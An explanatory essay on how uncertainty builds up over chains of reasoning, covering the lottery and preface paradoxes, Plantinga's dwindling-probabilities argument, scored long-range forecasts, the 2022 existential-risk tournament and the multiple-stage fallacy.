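Hume's argument concerns repeated doubts about one belief. Combining many beliefs, each slightly doubtful, raises a different problem. Many philosophers accept multi-premise closure, the principle that a person may believe whatever follows logically from several of her justified beliefs. A conclusion that follows from a single premise is at least as probable as that premise, but with several premises the uncertainties can add up, as Adams's result shows.

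Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, shows that the closure principle conflicts with the view that a belief is justified when its probability reaches some threshold, say 0.99. Take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so on that view a person is justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose. By closure, she is then justified in believing that every ticket will lose. But she knows that one of them will win, so this belief has a probability of zero.

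Raising the threshold doesn't avoid the paradox, because a larger lottery recreates it. Requiring complete certainty would avoid it, but would rule out almost every belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Roorda (1995) in which a person can fully believe that Millard Fillmore was the 13th president of the United States and still sensibly refuse a bet that wins her a dollar if he was and costs her a million dollars if he wasn't. If she gave the claim a probability of 1, she ought to take the bet.

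David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) arises without a lottery or a threshold. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one, but in the preface she apologises for the errors that must remain, since careful books of this length always turn out to have some. Suppose she makes 300 claims, each with a 0.99 probability of being true. Such a book has three errors on average, and if the errors are independent, the probability that it has none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. She seems justified in believing each claim and also in believing that at least one of them is false, although these 301 beliefs can't all be true. Closure would allow her to believe that her book has no errors, even though that is very unlikely.

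The preface is the harder case for defenders of closure. They can say that the lottery player isn't justified in believing that a particular ticket will lose, because she knows nothing about it except the odds. That reply is harder to make about the author, who has looked up a document or spoken to a witness for every claim. The author also can't rule out that her book is free of errors, whereas the lottery player knows that her 1,000 beliefs can't all be true. Someone who has researched each step of a long forecast is in the author's position.

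### Giving up the principle or keeping it

Kyburg himself gave up the principle, so that a person may believe each of many claims without believing all of them together. This agrees with the probabilities and still allows ordinary reasoning from a few premises. If each premise has a probability of 0.99, someone who wants a conclusion to have a probability of at least 0.9 can safely combine ten premises, but not 300. The uncertainties of the ten add up to no more than 0.1.

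Philosophers who keep the principle think that giving it up has unacceptable consequences. If a detective believes that either the cook or the gardener did it, and that the cook didn't, it seems absurd to say she may not conclude that the gardener did. Pointing out that someone's beliefs contradict one another would also be a much weaker criticism, because the preface writer could reply that her beliefs do too and are no worse for it.

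To keep closure, these philosophers have to explain why a very high probability is sometimes not enough for belief. Douven (2002) suggested that it is enough unless the claim belongs to a group whose members undermine one another. The lottery beliefs are such a group, because if the other 999 tickets lose, the last one must win. An example by Korb (1992) is a problem for this suggestion. It starts with any likely but uncertain claim, such as that a train will be on time, and adds, for each ticket, the claim that either the train will be late or that ticket will lose. Each added claim is very likely, but they can all be true only if the train is late, since one of the tickets will win. The claim that the train will be on time therefore belongs to an undermining group too. The same construction works for every uncertain claim, so Douven's rule would forbid believing any of them.

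Lara Buchak (2014) looks instead at the kind of evidence a person has. Suppose a bus hits a parked car at night. If we know only that the blue company runs 90% of the local buses, it seems wrong to believe outright that a blue bus did it. If a witness who is right 90% of the time says the bus was blue, believing it seems reasonable, though the probability is the same. This distinction gives a reason to reject the belief that a particular lottery ticket will lose, but it doesn't help with the preface paradox, where the author has more than statistics for every claim.

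Leitgeb (2017) keeps closure by letting the threshold for belief vary with the context. In his theory, the threshold equals the probability that everything the person believes is true, and it must be above one half. A forecaster can believe all ten steps of a chain only if she thinks it more likely than not that all ten are true.

The two sides give forecasters much the same advice. If closure fails, ten justified steps don't justify believing the whole chain. If it holds, someone who isn't justified in believing the whole chain isn't justified in believing all ten steps. Either way, the forecaster has to work out the probability that all ten steps are true.

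### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion have long argued about a real chain of this kind. In *Why Necessary?*, a section of *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga argues that ordinary historical research is not enough to establish the central claims of Christianity. He is a Christian himself and thinks that believers know these claims through the Holy Spirit. He took as his model an argument from Richard Swinburne's *Revelation* (1992).

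The argument has six steps. Plantinga estimates the probability of each one given the steps before it and background knowledge that nearly everyone shares.

| Step | Plantinga's estimate | Product so far, lowest values | Product so far, midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| God exists | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| God would make some revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian claims | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
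| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| The extension of those teachings is true | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Plantinga's final results are 0.21 and 0.35, and he considers his estimates generous. Even using the highest value in every range would give only 0.52. He concludes that a person who has only this argument should be agnostic.

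He calls the decline "the principle of dwindling probabilities". He suspects that people who argue this way show that a step is likely, add it to what they know, and move on, when they should multiply the probabilities. This is best-guess reasoning, and he illustrates the problem in a footnote with a die, which works like a lottery with six tickets. The die probably won't show a one, probably won't show a two, and so on for every number. Anyone who added all six claims to her knowledge would conclude that the die won't show any number.

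A higher product would not have satisfied Plantinga either. In *Rationality and public evidence*, a later reply to Swinburne, Plantinga (2001) remarks that someone who hears there is a 0.9 chance of rain should believe only that rain is very likely, not that it will rain. This standard is stricter than the threshold view in the lottery paradox, and readers can reject it without rejecting his arithmetic.

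### Other routes and stronger steps

Swinburne answers in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* that the central Christian claims could be true even if some of the six steps were false. For instance, God might have endorsed the teaching of the church Jesus founded even if it wasn't a sensible extension of Jesus's own teaching. Plantinga acknowledges this by putting the probability at *at least* 0.21 or 0.35, but he doesn't estimate how much the other routes would add. Leaving them out is part of the multiple-stage fallacy. Some steps, such as the existence of God and the resurrection, are part of Christian doctrine, so every route must include them. Other steps are not, and Swinburne concludes that the probability may fall much less than Plantinga calculates. At the midpoints, the estimates for the existence of God, a revelation and the resurrection multiply to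 about 0.60. If those estimates hold on every route, the other routes could raise the total from 0.34 to at most 0.60.

Swinburne also points out that a long chain can be very probable if its steps fit together well. Suppose someone takes a random sample of 90 widgets from a batch of 100 and finds that they are all red. He suggests 0.9 as a reasonable probability that the whole batch is red. That equals the probability that the 91st is red, times the probability that the 92nd is red if the 91st is, and so on up to the 100th. These ten probabilities must average about 0.99, and they can be so high because the 90 red widgets are evidence that each of the other ten is red.

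William Lane Craig, in *Problem of dwindling probabilities*, makes a similar point about Cygnus X-1, which most astronomers believe is a black hole. Their conclusion depends on six hypotheses, including general relativity and estimates of the object's mass and size. If each had a probability of 0.9, the product would be only 0.53, and Craig takes this to show that something is wrong with Plantinga's reasoning. But if each hypothesis really were only 0.9 likely given the others, 0.53 would be the right probability for all six being true. Astronomers can be more confident because their evidence makes many of the hypotheses far more likely than that. The example shows that long arguments can succeed, but not that Plantinga's estimates for the argument he examines are too low.

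### How new evidence can raise a conjunction

In the most important reply, *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?*, Timothy McGrew (2004) argued that Plantinga had misunderstood the structure of the historical case. Plantinga starts with an estimate of the probability that God exists, and each later step can only reduce it. But good testimony that Jesus rose from the dead would also be evidence that God exists, so an estimate made without that testimony doesn't limit how high the probability can be once it is included.

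In *A Cumulative Case Resurrection of Jesus* (2009), Timothy and Lydia McGrew illustrate this with an email. One morning, a woman who has never heard of Alvin Plantinga would think it improbable that a philosopher with that name, job and set of views exists. In the evening she receives an email from him. He can't have sent it unless he exists, so "he exists" must be at least as probable as "he exists and sent this email". But the email makes both claims much more probable, so it would be silly to conclude that he probably didn't send it because his existence seemed unlikely that morning.

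A small example with invented numbers shows what happens to the conjunction. A woman thinks there is a 0.5 chance that her brother has gone to Lisbon, and a 0.4 chance that he has visited the tile museum there if he has. The probability that he has done both is 0.2. Then she gets a postcard of the museum in his handwriting. She thinks the chance of getting such a card would be 0.5 if he had visited the museum, 0.05 if he had gone to Lisbon but not to the museum, and 0.01 if he hadn't gone to Lisbon at all. Multiplying each of these by the earlier probability of that possibility gives

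Lisbon and the museum: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.100

Lisbon but not the museum: 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015

not Lisbon: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

These add up to 0.12, and dividing each by 0.12 gives the new probabilities.

| | Before the postcard | After the postcard |
|---|---|---|
| He went to Lisbon | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| He visited the museum, if he went to Lisbon | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| He did both | 0.20 | 0.83 |

The conjunction's probability is now 0.83, higher than the 0.50 its first claim had before the postcard arrived. This doesn't break the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than any claim in it, because the rule applies to probabilities given the same evidence. It holds both before the postcard, when 0.20 is less than 0.50, and afterwards, when 0.83 is less than 0.96.

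Multiplying from the beginning of the chain also gives the right answer if the first estimate already takes the postcard into account. The new figures for the two steps, 0.96 and 0.87, multiply to 0.83. The mistake is to estimate the first step without the evidence for the later ones and then keep that figure fixed. Swinburne says that his own argument adds new historical evidence at each stage, so the probability of the whole can rise along the way.

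### What Plantinga conceded

According to Craig, Plantinga agreed with McGrew's analysis and said he had objected only to the way Swinburne originally put the argument. Swinburne replied that he had meant something like McGrew's version all along. But Lydia McGrew writes in *Pure philosophy of religion* (2010) that in their latest exchange Plantinga was still treating the probability of God's existence before the evidence for a miracle as if it were the probability afterwards.

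The passage that the McGrews quote from Plantinga's *Historical Arguments and Dwindling Probabilities* (2006) supports her. Plantinga imagines an agnostic who gives God's existence a probability of 0.5 and thinks the resurrection almost certain if God exists and almost impossible if not. He says the agnostic must give the resurrection a probability of about 0.5. That is correct if the 0.5 for God's existence already takes the testimony into account. If it doesn't, the agnostic is like a sister who reads the postcard and still gives Lisbon a probability of 0.5. Plantinga may have accepted the general point about evidence and still thought that the argument has to settle God's existence first.

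The historical case for the resurrection may still be weak. The McGrews estimate that the evidence is 10⁴⁴ times more likely if Jesus rose than if he didn't, assuming the gospels and Acts are generally reliable about ordinary facts. Most of that figure, a factor of 10³⁹, comes from treating thirteen men's testimony as independent and multiplying. They argue that dropping the independence assumption would strengthen their case, because liars would be unlikely to encourage one another to face death. But sincere witnesses can share a mistake. If a shared mistake had even a one-in-a-million chance of leading all thirteen to testify as they did, their testimony could favour the resurrection by a factor of at most about a million.

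Thomas Crisp (2009) accepted that new evidence can raise the probability of the earlier steps, but doubted that it raises it much in this case. The mere existence of some god, he argued, gives little reason to expect this particular testimony. If the testimony were twice as likely with a god as without one, it would raise a probability of 0.5 only to 0.67. Lydia McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, replies that the testimony may be unlikely if there is a god and still be vastly less likely if there isn't, and that the ratio between the two is what matters. She is right about the ratio, so the dispute depends on how easily ordinary causes could have produced the testimony, which is a historical question that the probability rules can't settle.

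### Evidence at each link

The postcard raised the probability of the whole story because it was something the woman had observed and would have been unlikely to observe if the story were false. A claim that is merely part of the story can't do this. Portugal (2012), in *Plantinga and the Bayesian Justification of Beliefs*, overlooks the difference. He supposes a sceptic gives Christian doctrine a probability of 0.1, and treats Plantinga's first three steps as evidence for it, which raises the figure to 0.45, then 0.81, then 0.91. These would be the right figures for someone who had learned that God exists, that God would make a revelation, and that Jesus's teachings can be extended in the right way. But the sceptic has learned none of these things, and gives the first a probability of only 0.2, so his probability for Christian doctrine stays at 0.1 until he learns them.

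Two chains of the same length can therefore deserve very different levels of confidence. In a well-supported chain, each link has evidence that would be surprising if the link were false, and evidence for a later link also supports the earlier links it depends on. In a chain that only adds claims, people accept each link only because it seems likely given the one before. Suppose the sister goes on to reason that her brother probably bought a tile, because about half of the museum's visitors do. She has learned nothing new about his trip, and her longer story has a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.83 for the story without the tile. If she found the receipt for the tile, she could be more confident that he bought it, that he visited the museum and that he went to Lisbon.

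## What does a list of steps leave out, and how have long-range forecasts fared?

A forecaster can have good evidence for every step in an argument and still be wrong about the conclusion. Her reasoning may contain a mistake, she may have missed a step, or something nobody had imagined may happen. She may also have learned the argument from people who already accepted it, while those who found it weak had stopped listening. Multiplying the probabilities of her steps doesn't account for any of these problems. Past forecasts give some idea of how much they matter, although few long-range forecasts are precise enough to score.

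### Doubt about the argument itself

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability of the catastrophe, X, is

P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is unsound) × P(unsound)

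This is the law of total probability again, with the soundness of the argument in place of the success of the chain. In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. Multiplied together, these add one in a million to the total probability, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

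Serious flaws may be more common than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Longer arguments also give more room for error. A 1999 analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

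Physicists had argued that the collider was safe partly because the Earth and Moon had survived billions of years of similar natural collisions. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning: if such collisions often destroyed planets, only people on the surviving planets would be around to look at the evidence. They corrected for this and still found no reason for alarm, putting the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

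The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. If it is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the total in the example is only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody can prove dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But since there is no plausible way it could, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out.

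Doubt about an argument matters most when the argument gives an extreme probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Anyone who adopts that as the overall probability must think that the chance of a flaw in the argument, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, is also below 10⁻⁴⁰. The same doubt changes a moderate probability only slightly. For example, a ten-step chain might give an outcome a probability of 0.35. If there is a 0.1 chance that its reasoning is wrong, and a 0.05 chance of the outcome in that case, the overall probability is 0.32.

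Adding an independent argument for a conclusion reduces the doubt, whereas adding a step to a chain of assumptions increases it. In their published analysis, Mangano and Steven Giddings argue that tiny black holes would evaporate. If the black holes didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, as they would have to do to be dangerous. And if they could lose it, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a million.

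### Steps nobody listed

A forecaster may reason correctly from an incomplete list of steps. The couple with the house might forget that the seller has to find somewhere to live first. Their probability of 0.40 would then be too high, because it leaves out a condition that might fail.

An omission can also make a figure too low. In March 1954, American scientists tested a nuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to release the energy of four to eight megatons of TNT. It released 15. Their model ignored the energy that lithium-7 would contribute, which turned out to be most of the total. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Even careful experts who know how much is at stake can leave something important off their list.

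One remedy is to add a final step, "and nothing else goes wrong", and estimate its probability from experience. If something unforeseen had delayed one in five similar house moves, the couple would multiply 0.40 by 0.8 and get 0.32. They shouldn't also lower the probabilities of the other four steps for the same reason, since that would count the doubt twice. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team of experts assess a risk while another tries to show that it is real, and that the teams take turns criticising each other. The second team may think of something the first one missed.

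### Alternatives nobody has conceived

Any team will miss some factors because nobody has discovered them yet. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Its real age is about 4.5 billion years. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which was still unknown.

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues that scientists are often in Kelvin's position. They have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, and a later generation has then thought of a different one that fitted the old evidence just as well. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Forecasters face it too, because someone who gives four possible futures probabilities that add up to 1 has left no probability for a fifth.

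But a false theory can still be good enough for a particular prediction. Newton's mechanics has given way to Einstein's, yet it still predicts the paths of most asteroids well. Kelvin's calculation failed because the missing factor directly affected the quantity he was calculating. Unconceived alternatives don't favour any particular rival prediction. They should lower confidence in a detailed scenario, but hardly at all in a vague prediction that would come true in most futures, including unimagined ones. A forecaster can't examine these alternatives one by one, but she can check how often developments in the same field have surprised experts and reserve some probability for them accordingly.

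### Arguments that only believers hear to the end

The economist Philip Trammell describes another problem in a blog post, *But have they engaged with the arguments?* People who hear an unusual claim usually listen to a first round of arguments. Those who find the arguments weak leave, and the rest go on to the next round, so after several rounds almost everyone who knows the whole case believes it.

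Suppose 1,000 people hear a five-step argument, and at each step 80% of the remaining listeners accept it and the rest leave. The audience falls to 800, 640, 512, 410 and then 328. All 328 believe the conclusion, and each of the 672 who left rejected a step that four in five listeners accepted. Although about two thirds of the original audience rejected the argument, a believer can truthfully say that everyone who heard all of it agrees with it, and that most people who considered any particular sceptic's objection thought it was wrong.

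The same sorting happens with true conclusions. Few people finish a degree in quantum mechanics, and nearly all who do accept the theory. Agreement among those who finish is weak evidence either way. It would be a mistake to dismiss a claim just because its supporters are a small group who have talked mainly to one another. Successful predictions are better evidence, as are the opinions of people chosen at random who hear the whole case. A sceptic may be wrong about the step she rejects but right that the whole chain is improbable.

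### Why few old forecasts can be scored

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. In its report *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence and found little to learn from most collections of old forecasts.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate they would have to be. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so it is impossible to tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident. Researchers also rarely had a simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending the existing trend. Without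 one, a list of easy predictions can look impressive.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but its scoring also had problems. In 1975, someone forecast which antennas three deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study counted this forecast as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

Muehlhauser concluded that Philip Tetlock's research on political experts came closest to what he needed. Tetlock has written that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out, but Muehlhauser points out that the decline was smaller than this suggests. The experts' forecasts for one or two years ahead accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and their longer forecasts, mostly for three to five years, accounted for about 13%.

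### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few questions with much longer horizons, and the 25-year forecasts could be scored in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away.

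The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The table gives average scores. The base-rate method assigns every question the same probability, the share of events that happened in that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

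| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear powers: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear powers: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell with time, but even at 25 years the forecasters did better than the base rate. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no similar advantage over other forecasters.

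On average, the 25-year forecasts were about six percentage points too high for nuclear weapons and three points too low for border changes. Forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, independently of the others, it has a 41% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Most people who began with a five-year probability of 10% or more gave longer-range figures lower than this calculation gives. A longer horizon can make a simple event more likely because the event has to happen only once in that time, even though it makes a detailed story less likely because every step has to succeed.

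Tetlock and colleagues also show that forecasters can agree on a final probability while disagreeing about the steps behind it. They imagine two forecasters in 1997. One gives North Korea a 20% chance of surviving for ten years and a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons if it does. The other swaps these figures. Both multiply their figures and get an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea. If they compared only that result, they would have no reason to discuss either step.

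The study is encouraging but small. The nuclear results depend on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the scale made them choose either 0% or 10% for unlikely events. The researchers had also chosen things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

### The 2022 existential-risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, held a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

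Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that AI specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters at 0.38%. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. In a later survey, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AI that could cheaply replace human labour existed by 2070. The same respondents had given 0.225% without that condition. Much of their optimism therefore depended on when they expected such AI to arrive.

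The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. This arrangement is closer to Trammell's ideal than a discussion among believers, because people with opposing views had a reason to read each other's arguments. But the audience was not random, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about these risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out.

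By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (school to postgraduate exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
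| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Faster progress in general would raise all four results, so these aren't four independent mistakes. But *AI forecasting two years in* describes an earlier group whose forecasts for MATH and MMLU were also too low.

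Progress since then has made these forecasts look even more cautious. MATH and MMLU have become too easy to distinguish between the leading models. Another tournament question, still open in December 2026, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI specialists who answered gave it 9%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The superforecasters' estimate now looks much too low.

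Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. No general rule that forecasters expect too much change, or too little, would have held across these subjects.

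Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individually, they did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit those methods. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

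### Base rates and unprecedented agents

Forecasters can do well over long periods when they have many similar cases and the quantity they are predicting changes slowly. By 1997, countries had been deciding for decades whether to build nuclear weapons, and specialists knew which ones had active programmes and serious enemies. Forecasters can start from a base rate and improve on it with knowledge of the particular country. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that long-range forecasts depend on so many conditional outcomes that they are more like opinion polls than predictions. This claim is too strong for nuclear proliferation, but it is a reasonable worry about events with no precedent.

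Nobody has scored a forecast of what an artificial agent far more capable than people would choose to do, because no such agent has existed. In the tournament, the forecasters who were most and least accurate on short-range questions gave similar estimates of the risks by 2100.

To reward people before the answers were known, the tournament paid them for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of the risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which may only show that they knew how their colleagues think. The wording of a question can also change estimates enormously when people have little to base them on. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for a percentage.

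The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on a test that draws questions from prediction markets and public data. But those questions are settled soon enough to score, so the results don't show how well these systems predict events decades away.

Even after a deadline passes, a single outcome may be weak evidence about a very small probability. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, and other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. The true risk may have been high even though no weapon was used. The tournament's earliest deadline for extinction from AI is 2030. Specialists gave extinction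 by then a 0.02% chance, and superforecasters gave it 0.0001%. If it doesn't happen, both groups will have almost perfect Brier scores, although one estimate was 200 times the other.

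## When does multiplying the steps make a forecast too low?

A forecaster can multiply a chain of probabilities correctly and still get a figure far below the truth. She may estimate the later steps without taking into account that the earlier ones would have succeeded, or she may be too cautious to give any step a high probability. She may also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. These errors make up the multiple-stage fallacy, which got its name from a dispute about Donald Trump's chances in 2016.

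### Trump's six stages

In August 2015, the American statistician Nate Silver wrote that Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination. He had to survive the early free-for-all and then closer scrutiny, do well in Iowa and New Hampshire, keep going as rivals dropped out, collect enough delegates, and win at the party convention. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage. Six 50% chances multiply to 1/64, or about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2%.

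By March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Two more at 50% would leave him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave him 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, used the example in a Facebook post to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He accepted that a low figure might have been reasonable in August, since Trump surprised many people. But he objected to the 50% for each of the last two stages, because if Trump had already passed four, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed.

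Silver came to think 2% was too low, though Trump's nomination doesn't prove it, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that Silver still gave Trump only 12 or 13% in early January, and published a long account of his mistake in May. Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with Silver that the mistake was not building a real statistical model. Silver now thought he should have started at 10 to 12%. Six equal stages multiply to 11% if each has a probability of 0.69, so a fairly small increase at every stage would have been enough.

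### When the steps share a cause

Some invented numbers show how much Silver's method could miss. Suppose Trump was either a weak candidate, with a 0.3 chance of passing each stage, or a strong one, with a 0.9 chance. In August, a forecaster thinks he is twice as likely to be weak as strong. Taken on its own, each stage then has a probability of

2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.5

which is Silver's figure. But the probability that Trump passes all six is

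2/3 × 0.3⁶ + 1/3 × 0.9⁶ = 0.18

or more than eleven times as high as 1/64. The difference arises because each success makes it more likely that he is a strong candidate.

| Stage | Probability of passing, given the earlier successes | Probability of passing every stage so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

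After four successes, the forecaster is 98% sure that Trump is strong. She gives him a 79% chance of passing the last two stages, close to the markets' figure.

The forecaster may set the later probabilities too low even if she knows they should be conditional. Yudkowsky suspects that people who only imagine Trump winning four stages change their minds much less than people who watch him do it. If the forecaster moved each later probability only halfway from 0.5 to its correct value, her total would be about 6%, a third of the right answer.

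Success at one step can also make a later step less likely. If the couple buying a house offer more than it is worth, the seller is more likely to accept, but the bank may refuse to lend them that much. Multiplying separate estimates would then make the forecast too high. The result is too low when the steps tend to succeed together, such as when they all depend on a candidate's popularity.

### Steps that should be close to certain

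The markets' 74% corresponds to roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Yudkowsky points out that these figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to compare them with. Someone who has read that people are too sure of themselves may be unwilling to give such high probabilities.

That unwillingness lowers the forecast more as the number of steps grows. If a forecaster divides an event with a probability of 0.74 into equally likely steps, each one needs a probability of 0.86 for two steps, 0.95 for six, and 0.985 for twenty. If she never gives any step more than 0.9, her total for the same event is still 0.74 with two steps, but it falls to 0.53 with six and 0.12 with twenty. Yudkowsky warns that people who want an outcome to look improbable will be tempted to list more stages.

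The same method can make a disaster look likely. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, imagines someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI for a hundred years. She knows nothing in particular about the year 2093, so she gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving it, and she does the same for every other year. Multiplying her figures gives a 37% chance of surviving the century, which implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. She would probably not have given that answer if asked about the whole century at once.

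Raising every step's probability to 0.95 in response would be a mistake, because many people are already too confident. A forecaster can learn whether her estimates tend to be too high or too low only by checking her own record.

### Other ways to the same result

The third error is to treat a step as necessary when it isn't. If Trump hadn't collected enough delegates to win outright, he might still have won a contested convention. If he had a 0.1 chance of falling short and then a 0.3 chance of winning at the convention, that route would add only 0.03 to his chances. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the error did not matter much in Silver's forecast.

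Other routes to an outcome matter more when the main one is unlikely. If a chain has a probability of 0.05, and the outcome has a 0.1 chance of happening some other way when the chain fails, the outcome's total probability is about 0.15. About two thirds of that comes from routes the chain leaves out.

### Defending the method

These errors come from the choice of steps or their probabilities, not from multiplying them. The chain rule is a theorem, so if the steps are necessary and the conditional probabilities are right, the product is right too, however small. An estimate is not wrong just because it has many stages, so a critic who calls it a "multiple-stage fallacy" has to show which probability is too low or which route to the outcome is missing.

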